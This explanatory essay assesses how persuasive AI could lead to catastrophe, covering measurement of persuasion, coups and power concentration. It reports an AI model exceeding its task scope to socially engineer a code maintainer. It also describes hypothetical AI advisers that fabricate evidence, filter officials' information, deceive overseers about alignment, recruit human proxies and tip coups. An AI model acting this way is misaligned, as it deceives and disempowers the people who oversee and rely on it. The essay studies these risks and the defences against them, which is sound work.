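# Persuasive AI used by misaligned actors: how high it should rank among catastrophic risks

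## What the claim says and how persuasion is measured

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. The term mostly refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can argue for almost any position and tailor each reply to what the other person has just written. Some researchers consider persuasive AI one of the gravest dangers of AI, because hostile people could use these systems, or because a system with harmful aims could use persuasion to achieve them. Others think the danger is exaggerated. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because writers define "persuasion" and "superhuman" differently, and partly because readers can't interpret a laboratory effect of "ten points" without knowing what the points measure.

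### Two versions of the claim

The claim is roughly that AI systems are becoming so persuasive that a misaligned actor, meaning one whose aims run against the interests of most people, could use that ability to cause a catastrophe, and that the chance of this is high enough to rank it near the top of AI risks. The actor may be a person, a group, a state or an AI system.

In the first version, hostile humans use the AI as a tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, collected recent cases in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). State-linked actors built false identities with AI to get hired as IT workers at Western companies, and extremist groups used it to scale up recruitment. AI mostly adds labour here. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points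 out that scams and personalised influence campaigns have always needed human workers, which has kept them small.

In the second version, a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, does the persuading itself. AISI reports a minor instance from its own testing in the summer of 2026. A model working on a cyber security challenge went outside the permitted scope and tried social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted. The larger worry also involves a human who holds a permission the system lacks. An undated forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that people will have excellent reasons to trust a powerful AI's advice, so the usual picture of a pushy salesman is wrong for this case. The danger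 it describes is that nobody will notice the one bad piece of advice.

Unlike a propaganda office, which has to find an audience, an AI system that already works inside a company or a ministry has one. Some of the people it talks to may have the job of checking it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the human auditors of AI systems among the possible targets of persuasion.

### Persuasion, manipulation and catastrophe

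The most widely used vocabulary comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. The paper uses "persuasion" for influence that a person could in theory resist, which excludes coercion, such as a threat of violence. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative, even without false statements.

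El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Some writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserve "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The broader sense is more useful for ranking a catastrophic risk, because an honest-looking argument built on incomplete information can do as much damage as a lie.

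*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant them to. Its example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, even though Google didn't want to convince him of that.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or a lasting seizure of power by a few people. Fraud against a pensioner falls well short of this. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the best-known account of permanent loss of control, in which misaligned systems seek power until they have disempowered humanity altogether. Persuasion would be one of the ways they gain that power.

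### From "persuasion tools" to "superhuman persuasion"

The idea developed on internet forums about AI risk. In 2020 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted there about "persuasion tools", such as chatbots and software that coaches a human persuader. He worried most about damage to society's collective judgement.

Beth Barnes's 2021 *Risks from AI persuasion* describes three systems to show what dangerous persuasion might look like. The strongest is an AI avatar that has an even chance of becoming the source a person trusts most for the next few days, even though the person knows it may lie and fake its evidence. The second is a companion that, after some months, sways a user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. The third is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that the user defers to it on questions they cannot check and lets it filter the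 news. Barnes gave the first a 15% chance, and the other two 30% each, of becoming feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called these "very made-up numbers". The one-year condition matters because once AI can plan that well, manipulation is only one of many ways it might gain power, and persuasion is no longer a separate problem.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar prediction in an October 2023 post. He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before" it surpassed people in general intelligence (cited in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026), but he did not define "superhuman". The writer Linch, of the research organisation Forethought, has since offered a rough scale in two essays, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) and *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026).

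| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person with no special skill |
| Median professional, at their own task | A salesperson making a sale, a diplomat in a negotiation |
| Peak human | Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk |
| Superhuman | Clearly better than the peak tier on several important dimensions |

Linch's top tier is something like a politician substantially better than Clinton, and does not require a phrase that hijacks the brain. Linch places mid-2026 systems between the professional and peak tiers in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the median professional outside them. The second estimate rests on an impression that little has visibly changed outside the laboratory, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

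Tadepalli looks at mostly the same laboratory results and calls frontier models superhuman "on paper". The two writers disagree less than it seems, because AI's advantage over expert humans in short text conversations covers one dimension of persuasion and Linch requires several. Linch's idea of persuasion is also much broader than anything researchers have tested. It includes building relationships over time and changing what people think others will do, such as by convincing each general that all the others support a coup.

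### Measuring a persuasive effect

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to a conversation or message and question them before and after.

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half of them then discuss the policy with an AI that argues for it. The other half, the control group, chat with an AI about something neutral. Everyone then rates the policy again, and the first group averages 49 and the control group 41. The control group's average rose by one point without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 49 − 41 = 8 points.

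The same result can look quite different in other units. If individual answers have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations, which can be compared across studies that use different scales. If the researchers instead count supporters, meaning everyone above 50, they might find 48% in the first group and 36% in the control group, a gap of 12 percentage points. Papers use "percentage points" both for points on the attitude scale and for shares of people, so it is worth checking which is meant.

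An average shift of 8 points could also mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 40 and the rest not at all. The second pattern would matter far more to someone who needs only a few converts. The measured effect also depends partly on chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error here is about two points either way, but with 100 it would be about seven, nearly as large as the effect.

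Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Real studies refine this scheme. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three 0–100 questions per issue, used a non-political chat with ChatGPT-4o as the control, and adjusted for each person's starting attitude. To measure behaviour, they gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much each donated to charity, so one percentage point equals one penny. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used five-point agreement scales. A chatbot arguing for immigrants' access to public benefits raised their index of support by 0.363 scale points. On one question in the index, about college tuition, the share of supporters rose by about 13 percentage points.

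What the control group sees matters as much as the unit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), gave the control group information cards that favoured one side. Its effects therefore show how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does, which isn't comparable to an effect measured against small talk. The study also measured separately how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their minds. Frequent use of the tactics did not consistently predict changed minds, so counting manipulative sentences in a transcript is a poor substitute for questioning the person who read them.

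Asking people how convincing a message seems is no better. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying on such ratings, because earlier research found that perceived and actual effectiveness are rarely correlated.

### From a changed mind to a catastrophe

An effect in an experiment is still a long way from disaster. Six things have to hold:

1. Ability. The system can change minds on the matter in question under good conditions. Laboratory studies mostly measure this.
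2. Exposure. The message reaches the target. Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller the point that people must first receive a message before they can accept it, and observe that most AI studies skip this step by paying participants to pay attention.
3. Acceptance. This particular target, with their own interests and suspicions, goes along with it.
4. Durability. The change lasts until the person acts. In the immigration experiment a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks. That may be too little for an election and more than enough for a request that someone approves within the hour.
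5. A target whose choice matters. This could be an electorate, or one official with access to something dangerous.
6. Failure of correction. Colleagues, journalists, courts or rival persuaders do not catch the error in time.

If each link has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain holds less than 2% of the time. At 90% per link, it holds 53% of the time. Modest disagreements about each link therefore produce large disagreements about the total, which partly explains why informed people's estimates differ so much. Carlsmith reasoned the same way about power-seeking AI in general, put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised that estimate.

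Multiplying the probabilities of the links can give an estimate that is too low or too high, though. The links are not independent. If people talk to an AI companion every evening, they are regularly exposed to its messages, and the effects are probably much more likely to last. An attacker can also try again. If one approach to one person works 1% of the time, 300 independent approaches have about a 95% chance of at least one success. That chance is lower if the approaches are not independent, for example because one alert target warns the rest.

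The hardest step in the chain also differs between the two versions of the claim. A foreign propaganda campaign struggles mainly to get people to see its messages. A misaligned assistant inside an AI company has an audience from the first day, and the open questions are whether its overseers believe it and whether anyone else is checking what it says.

### What a ranking has to weigh

A risk's ranking depends on its severity and timing as well as its probability, which is the product of the chain. Linch argues that even without a takeover, very strong persuasion could be catastrophic by filling people with false beliefs just as they have to manage the arrival of superhuman AI. Timing matters because a danger that arrives first may leave less time to prepare, or may shape how society handles later ones. Linch now considers it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion will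 arrive ahead of fully automated AI research.

Another criterion is neglect, or whether enough people already work on the problem. Linch complains that many in AI safety treat persuasion as one item among many to track. The last criterion is how much anyone can do to reduce the risk. A smaller risk can deserve attention before a larger one if it has an inexpensive remedy and the larger one has none.

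Barnes's early estimate shows how the criteria conflict. *Risks from AI persuasion* puts the threat at "maybe 10x smaller" than that of alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended, but close enough in size to justify work on it if good interventions exist. Barnes adds that this estimate covers only persuasion as a problem separate from alignment. Perhaps a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios would also involve persuasion on the scale of a whole society, and almost all would involve some deception.

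## How persuasion could lead to catastrophe

Persuasion can lead to catastrophe only if the people it reaches act on it, for example by signing an order, handing over a password, or staying at home on the day of a coup. Writers on the subject describe four ways this could happen. A misaligned AI could recruit human helpers. It could mislead the officials and engineers who rely on its advice. A ruler or a company could use AI to take power or keep it. And persuasion from many sources at once could weaken a society's judgement until it handles every other danger worse. These routes need very different amounts of persuasive skill, and misleading people who already trust the AI's advice may need hardly any.

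### A misaligned AI recruits human helpers

Tadepalli notes that an AI that cannot yet do much by itself could talk people into doing things for it.

1. A misaligned AI exists, and more power would help it achieve its aims.
2. The system cannot get that power alone, because it has no hands, no legal standing and no access to certain rooms and machines.
3. It can find people who have these things and get them to help.
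4. Their help puts the system in a position that the rest of humanity can no longer reverse.

Whether such a system will exist is a question for the wider debate on alignment. If it does, it could use persuasion to recruit people, perhaps without deceiving them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) compares a persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys shares from one customer and later sells them to another at a small profit. Everyone gets something they wanted. A persuader can likewise find an action that benefits both sides and present true evidence for it. Binder thinks AI could be superhumanly good at finding such actions, and treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be.

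If a misaligned system would gain from more computing power and a company would profit from a new data centre, an accurate business plan would be enough to persuade the company to build it. Honest persuasion has a limit, because nobody would knowingly agree to lose control permanently. But each helper judges only their own step, and a series of steps that were each a good deal could lead to an outcome none of them would have accepted.

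The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on less rational motives. Its main evidence is "AI psychosis", an informal name for people becoming delusional during long exchanges with a chatbot, some of whom wreck their own lives for no gain. The essay concludes that a superintelligence would easily find humans willing to do its bidding. This goes well beyond the evidence, since the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, as the essay concedes, and delusional people make poor conspirators. One commenter imagines a likeable AI with a circle of talented people attached to it, but has the impression that the most useful recruits, such as security experts and engineers, are unusually resistant to such attachment. The commenter also thinks an AI could be most valuable as a go-between, because five people with different skills could get a lot done if a shared intermediary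 helped them trust each other.

Another commenter asks what the AI would do with its followers. If it still needs humans to run the power stations and factories, it can't get rid of them, and its rule might look much like that of a chief executive who has locked in a set of values for everyone. The reply in the thread is that the AI would convince people that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that can run an economy, and take over once they exist. On this account, the AI uses persuasion to gain permission and time. Keeping up the deception until the robots are built, among all the people who work with the system and might notice something wrong, is probably the hardest part of the route.

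In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that an AI would have to overcome so many obstacles that takeover is improbable, and that the delay would give the world time to become alert to the threat. Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable. As a company commander in the US military, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and most of it has no internet connection. The military is also slow to modernise. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

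This works better against hacking than against persuasion. Human crews block a hacker, but a persuader can try to win them over. Steckler's own list of takeover methods includes talking people into manufacturing weapons and cajoling leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Subordinates would still have to obey such an order, however, so many more people might refuse or ask why. Slow procurement is also a problem for any plan that depends on waiting for robots.

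### Why "slightly super" might be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which addresses how good the persuader would have to be, grew out of an argument with a friend who believed in something like an "efficient market for power". In an efficient stock market, other traders have already taken the obvious bargains. The friend thought that ambitious people had likewise already tried the easy ways to gain power, and that societies had learned to resist them. An attacker can take over a computer suddenly, the friend said, but humans notice when something strange is happening and push back.

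According to the essay, taking over a state can't require skill far above the human range, because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did it with human abilities. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, which is how Stalin got the atomic bomb. An AI could therefore choose one or more human proxies and help them rise to power.

An obvious objection is that these men were lucky, since many agitators as ambitious as Lenin died in obscurity. The essay accepts that most fail but argues that an AI could back many proxies at once and put more effort into those who make progress. The AI could also wait, as Lenin did through years of failure until war created an opportunity.

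A modest advantage in persuasion also matters more when several people have to agree. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous step needs the approval of three executives who decide independently. A skilled human persuader with a 30% chance of convincing each executive has just under a 3% chance of convincing all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). An AI with a 45% chance of convincing each one has about a 9% chance of convincing all three. Being one and a half times as likely to convince each executive makes the AI more than three times as likely to get the step approved. Requiring three approvals is still a useful safeguard, because the AI fails about nine times out of ten.

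Whom an AI persuades may matter more than how persuasive it is. The essay names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people, so a company whose leader acted for an AI could ship spyware to anyone. The essay predicts that these leaders would be easy to win over, because the industry selects for people who think AI will turn out well and because people are fond of what they have helped to create. This is a guess about character with no evidence behind it. A chief executive also answers to a board, and engineers might notice spyware in the code.

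Another weakness of the historical comparison is that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte ruled for themselves, while an AI that raises a dictator to power has to control that dictator afterwards. People who fight their way to the top of a state are often disloyal to those who helped them. The case for "slightly super" is more convincing where the target already holds the relevant power and the AI needs one decision from them. Whether AI can exceed the best human persuaders at all is a separate question.

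### Advisers that people have good reason to trust

A misaligned AI would not have to earn the trust of officials and developers who already use it every day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* centers on the example of a busy politician whose AI secretly aims to turn the politician against a longtime human adviser. The AI tells the politician that the adviser is disloyal. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent. The AI fabricates a think-tank report that makes the adviser's foreign policy suggestions look misguided. Constituents' emails, some real and some synthetic, demand action on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available.

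The politician has also learned to listen to the AI's warnings, because an earlier one about an infrastructure bill went unheeded and the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Half a dozen sources, all of which trace back to the same AI, now seem to confirm the new warning.

The post lists what usually makes people believe something: a source that has been right before, agreement among the people around them, the word of an authority, repetition, self-interest, consistency with what they already think, and evidence. A powerful AI adviser could have nearly all of these in its favour at once. Deliberate checking is the main defence, but it is slow, and an official who verifies everything may lose out to rivals who don't.

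The post discusses three objections. The first is that governments might adopt AI too slowly for it to matter, but in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the model Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The second is that people might reject claims they have reason to dislike, but an AI can frame most requests as serving the listener's interests. The third is that someone might expose the lie. The post argues that people have often kept false beliefs after being corrected, and that an AI which summarises the news and mail can keep the correction from reaching them. Rival AI systems could help if they had both the motive and the access to expose each other's deception, but the official might still dismiss their disagreement as another AI mistake.

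A commenter gives a British example of unchecked AI output being used in a public decision. Police banned Israeli football fans from a match, and the evidence they cited included a previous visit by the team, which an AI had invented. Nobody created the falsehood deliberately, so the case shows only how little checking an official document may receive. The error was discovered, however, and the local police chief resigned over the affair.

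The most substantial criticism in the comments compares persuasive AI with human experts. The critic argues that technical advisers are often mildly misaligned, since they exaggerate the threats in their own field or lean towards one party. These advisers have influence but are not extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The critic also expects developers to control what their systems say on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned, and asks what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that a human adviser could not.

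The author replies that a human expert reaches only a few decision-makers, who still judge the expert's motives for themselves and hear from people who disagree. An AI could be assistant, gatekeeper and strategist to many officials at once. The author's response to the request for a concrete example is weaker. It gives no single fatal decision and suggests only that many decisions, such as distrusting a particular adviser, could add up to a disaster even though each is harmless alone.

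More specifically, persuasion could lead to catastrophe by influencing developers' decision to trust the next AI system. If developers ask their current model whether its successor is safe to deploy, and the model has already persuaded them to doubt the engineer who urges caution, one false answer could lead them to deploy a dangerous system.

By the end of the exchange, the critic agrees that people would be strongly tempted to defer to systems this capable on every question of strategy. But the critic thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for this, since the argument hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is, and would rather call it the problem of building trustworthy advisers. It still counts as persuasion under the broad definition, but the name affects what people do about it. Training a model to argue less forcefully does nothing if people already accept its plain statements. Honesty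 tests and independent checks might help, and so might some of the precautions in the post on powerful misaligned AIs, such as denying the AI a large shared memory across government, which would make it harder for separate copies to give consistent accounts.

The scenario assumes a system that lies on purpose, resists further training and meets no effective opposition from other systems. It is meant to be close to the worst case. If the AI merely had biases, the comparison with human experts would look much stronger.

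### Rulers and companies that use persuasion to hold power

Developers' control over what their systems say about the biggest questions protects people only if the developers are trustworthy. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, raises this problem in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The essay lists propaganda as one of four tools that could help someone seize power with AI, along with autonomous weapons, surveillance and strategic advice. Amodei starts from "AI psychosis" and AI girlfriends, which suggest that existing models already have a strong psychological influence on people. He thinks a much more powerful assistant with years of knowledge about each user could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. A ruler could then keep a population loyal under a level of repression that would otherwise cause a revolt.

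Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. The companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

The argument depends heavily on the step from persuading some users to persuading most of a population, and cases of delusion and infatuation are little evidence for that step. Another objection is that societies could develop defences, for instance by immunising people against propaganda. Amodei answers that only comparably powerful AI could provide such defences, which makes protection depend on a balance of power. That balance may not last if the leading AI builds its own successor and pulls further ahead. A balance between states would also not protect citizens from their own government.

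If campaigns, lobbyists and newspapers all draft their arguments with the same few AI models, the companies that supply those models can tilt a close contest without brainwashing anybody, by deciding what the models will argue. A model might write a vivid case for one side of a referendum and a flat, heavily qualified one for the other. Each campaign sees only its own drafts, so neither can easily spot the difference. Some tilt is unavoidable, because any rule about what a model will or won't argue, even one that most people would support, favours someone.

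Competition between AI companies limits this risk for now. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top companies are within months of one another and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, so a campaign that gets weak drafts from one can switch to another. Cotra worries about a future in which one company pulls ahead. If AI propaganda became strong enough, people might need AI to filter what reaches them, and whoever supplied the filter would decide what got through. Amodei suggests that companies publicly commit not to use their products for propaganda in their own favour.

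There is a good argument that persuasion will matter less to would-be dictators as AI improves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace them all with AI systems loyal to one person would not need to win supporters. On this argument, persuasion is most useful while humans still hold those jobs. The paper describes a scenario in which a head of state with sole access to superhuman political strategy and persuasion wins landslide elections with finely tuned messages, surveils the public, sues opponents, and eventually dissolves the legislature with little opposition.

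In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures rest largely on gut feeling and cover every method of seizing power, not just persuasion. But they suggest that a company would gain most from persuading the officials who could shut it down.

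### How a change in expectations can tip a coup

Persuasion can also work by changing what people think others will do, and military coups are the standard example. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had been on either side of one. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that most of these officers said they joined the side they expected to win and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

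Singh calls this a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Davidson describes another tactic from the book in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025). The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Nobody objects, and each commander takes the others' silence for support.

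In a hypothetical country, 100 officers command troops, and a coup succeeds if more than half of them join. The officers differ in how many others they want on board before they join.

| Officers | When each of them joins |
|---|---|
| 10 plotters | Whatever the others do |
| 30 opportunists | If they expect at least 30 officers to join in total |
| 30 cautious officers | If they expect at least 40 to join in total |
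| 30 loyalists | Never |

At first everyone expects only the ten plotters to act. The opportunists won't join a group that small, so nobody else acts and the expectation proves correct. The government looks secure, even though 70 of its 100 officers would desert it under the right conditions.

Now suppose a rumour convinces everyone that 30 officers will join. The opportunists then join the ten plotters, making 40, which is enough to bring in the cautious officers. The total reaches 70 and the coup succeeds. If everyone had expected 29 instead, only the plotters would have moved, even though every officer's opinion of the government would have been the same.

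In the same example, a slight advantage in ordinary persuasion could decide the outcome. Suppose the plotters talk 15 of the opportunists into joining unconditionally, and everybody can see who has committed. That makes 25, too few to bring in anyone else, and the coup fails. If an AI helps the plotters convince five more, the total reaches 30, so the remaining ten opportunists join, and then the 30 cautious officers. The coup now has 70 members and succeeds.

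Real officers don't have such exact thresholds or share the same information, so no plotter could calculate the tipping point this precisely. But successful coups have started small. Davidson and colleagues mention 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They also describe a scenario in which most of the military takes strategic advice from the same AI system. A few conspirators hack it, and it tells everyone simultaneously that the coup has broad support and that its success is already settled. In the invented example, that message would lift all 100 officers' expectations past the tipping point. It wouldn't need to be eloquent, because the officers already trust the system and don't know it has been hacked.

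Orbach's criticisms of Singh apply here too. During the 1944 plot against Hitler, many officers believed the conspirators' assurances until the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took over a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. A false impression of unanimity lasts only until someone credible contradicts it. An AI adviser that everyone consults could give plotters the near-monopoly on information that a captured radio station once did, but officers could still check what it told them by telephone or with colleagues. Buying AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would make it harder to create a false impression of unanimity.

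Expectations can also help a government. The hardliners who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's camp spread claims that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them, and in Singh's account this misinformation helped to break the coup. An AI that served a legitimate government could also undermine a coup by changing expectations, preferably by publishing true information about who was still loyal.

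### Worse judgement about every other danger

The remaining route does not require a plot. In 2020, Kokotajlo predicted that persuasion tools would improve gradually, that defences would improve too, and that the net loss to society's collective judgement would be noticeable but not massive. Kokotajlo still thought this deserved attention, because a society with poorer judgement is worse at noticing and solving all its problems, including war, extremism and misaligned AI. Poorer judgement also leaves less time to prevent a disaster, and that time can run out well before the disaster happens.

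Persuasive AI could lead to catastrophe through competition between ideologies. Movements would use persuasion tools to keep their members loyal and to recruit outsiders. Large movements have more money and data, so they would have better tools, and the likely result is fewer camps, each stronger and more uniform. Small advantages can matter because they compound. If each round of sharing spreads one message 10% further than a rival message, it reaches about 2.6 times as many people after ten rounds and almost seven times as many after twenty. Such gaps don't keep growing for long, because audiences run out and rivals copy whatever works.

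Better argument tools might help the truth, since the side that is right should have an advantage when both sides can find the best case for their position. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that earlier media followed a similar pattern, with a few powerful voices dominating at first and accuracy improving as more joined in. Kokotajlo was unconvinced, because two decades of search engines and social media had not visibly made public debate more truthful. On this view, science and business reward people for being right, but politics and religion mostly don't. Both sides are relying on impressions, since nobody has a good measure of a whole society's judgement.

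*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that could become permanent. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI takes over work, decisions, art and companionship, that need fades, and people could lose their influence without any AI or person planning it. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also note that AI would give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise against the change. In this account, people lose influence mainly because machines outcompete them. Persuasion makes resistance harder, but most of the process would continue without it.

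Linch adds that strong persuasion could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. That might make the future worse even if everyone in it were content, and it is unclear who would be able to notice the problem.

The risk from this route is also hard to estimate, because persuasion causes harm by making some other danger more likely. Suppose all other causes together carry a 10% risk of catastrophe over some period, and poorer judgement raises that to 11%. Persuasion has added one percentage point, but afterwards people would blame the war or the runaway AI. An estimate that includes the extra point under both persuasion and war or misalignment counts it twice.

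## Theoretical arguments about the limits of persuasion

Some routes to catastrophe need only ordinary persuasive skill, but all of them become easier if AI can go well beyond the best human persuaders. Sceptics doubt that it can, because in some tasks extra skill soon stops helping. A bright child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and then no opponent, however intelligent, can beat that child. In chess, extra skill keeps helping for much longer, which is why computers could far surpass the world champions. Much of the argument about superhuman persuasion is about whether persuasion is more like tic-tac-toe or chess.

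### What history shows about persuasive talent

Sceptics on AI risk forums argue that no one in history has clearly been able to persuade others at will. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in one country, and often in a crisis that suited them. Nobody did it repeatedly in very different political systems, the way a chess champion can beat opponents anywhere. Hypnosis mostly works on people who want it to work. Salespeople need some skill, but above a fairly low level, the best are mainly those who find the right customers and make many attempts. If circumstances and luck decide so much, extra intelligence should bring quickly diminishing returns.

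The record is weaker evidence than it looks. A political career takes decades, and someone who has won power in France has little reason to start again in Brazil, so there would be few repeat winners even if the talent transferred perfectly. Skill is also much harder to distinguish from luck in a single contest than in a long series. If one persuader succeeds 52% of the time and another 50%, nobody will notice the difference after a dozen attempts, but over a million conversations the better one persuades 20,000 more people. The point about salespeople even favours AI, since software can search for suitable targets and try again at very little cost.

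History is decent evidence against the possibility of a persuader that can convert anyone it chooses, but much weaker evidence against one that does somewhat better than people across an enormous number of conversations.

### Whether evolution has left room for improvement

Human ancestors depended on winning allies and mates, so natural selection has been improving persuasion for a very long time, with no comparable pressure to improve algebra. People may therefore already be close to the limit in persuasion but nowhere near it in mathematics, in which case AI should overtake them in mathematics much earlier. Selection also made listeners harder to persuade, because people who were easily talked into giving up their food left fewer descendants.

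But evolution could only improve persuasion within the limits of the human body, and Burtell and Woodside list several of these limits that AI lacks. An AI can draft many replies and send the most promising one, talk for as long as the other person wants to, and adjust its approach using what happened in all its other conversations. The best experimental evidence is consistent with this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead over expert humans to how much information it provides and how quickly. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, coached experts could match it, so people may be near the limit for persuaders who write at that pace.

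If the persuasiveness of an AI's drafts follows a bell curve, choosing the best of many drafts has diminishing returns. The best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average draft, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The AI also has to know which draft is best. If its predictions correlate with the real effect at 0.3, the draft it picks out of 1,000 will be only about one standard deviation better than average. Inaccurate predictions are a realistic worry, because earlier research cited in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found that language models and people differ significantly in which messages they judge persuasive. A company with millions of daily conversations could correct its model's predictions from experience, but a system that gets one chance to persuade one official could not.

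Burtell and Woodside add that AI has no reputation to worry about in the way people do, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. All copies of a popular model share a name, so a lie exposed in one conversation can damage trust in millions of others. Listeners also have less reason to believe promises from a speaker with nothing to lose. The paper also lists some disadvantages: an AI has no body language, cannot taste the food in the restaurant it recommends, and may face the distrust people often feel towards new technology.

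### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Roughly, listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the message fits what they already know. There is a good evolutionary reason to expect such mechanisms. If people believed whatever they heard, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them, and listeners would do better to ignore everyone. Communication has survived, so listeners must be catching or deterring enough lies to make listening worthwhile.

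The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, applied the idea to mass persuasion in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). The book's page, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, calls the mechanisms "open vigilance" because they let in good evidence as well as keeping out bad claims. Mercier holds that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, including those by priests, politicians and advertisers. Harkness (2020) reports Mercier's finding that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches did not win over most people. According to strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, companies spent more than half a trillion dollars on advertising in 2018, and it probably had little effect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier said that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

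This is a strong case against the idea that a speech can hypnotise a nation, and the small measured effects of human election campaigns support it. But a chatbot can tailor its message to each user and answer their objections, which a speech cannot do. The German example also shows that a catastrophe may require little mass belief. Most Germans may have remained unmoved by the speeches, but the regime still had enough supporters, and enough obedience from the rest, to start a world war.

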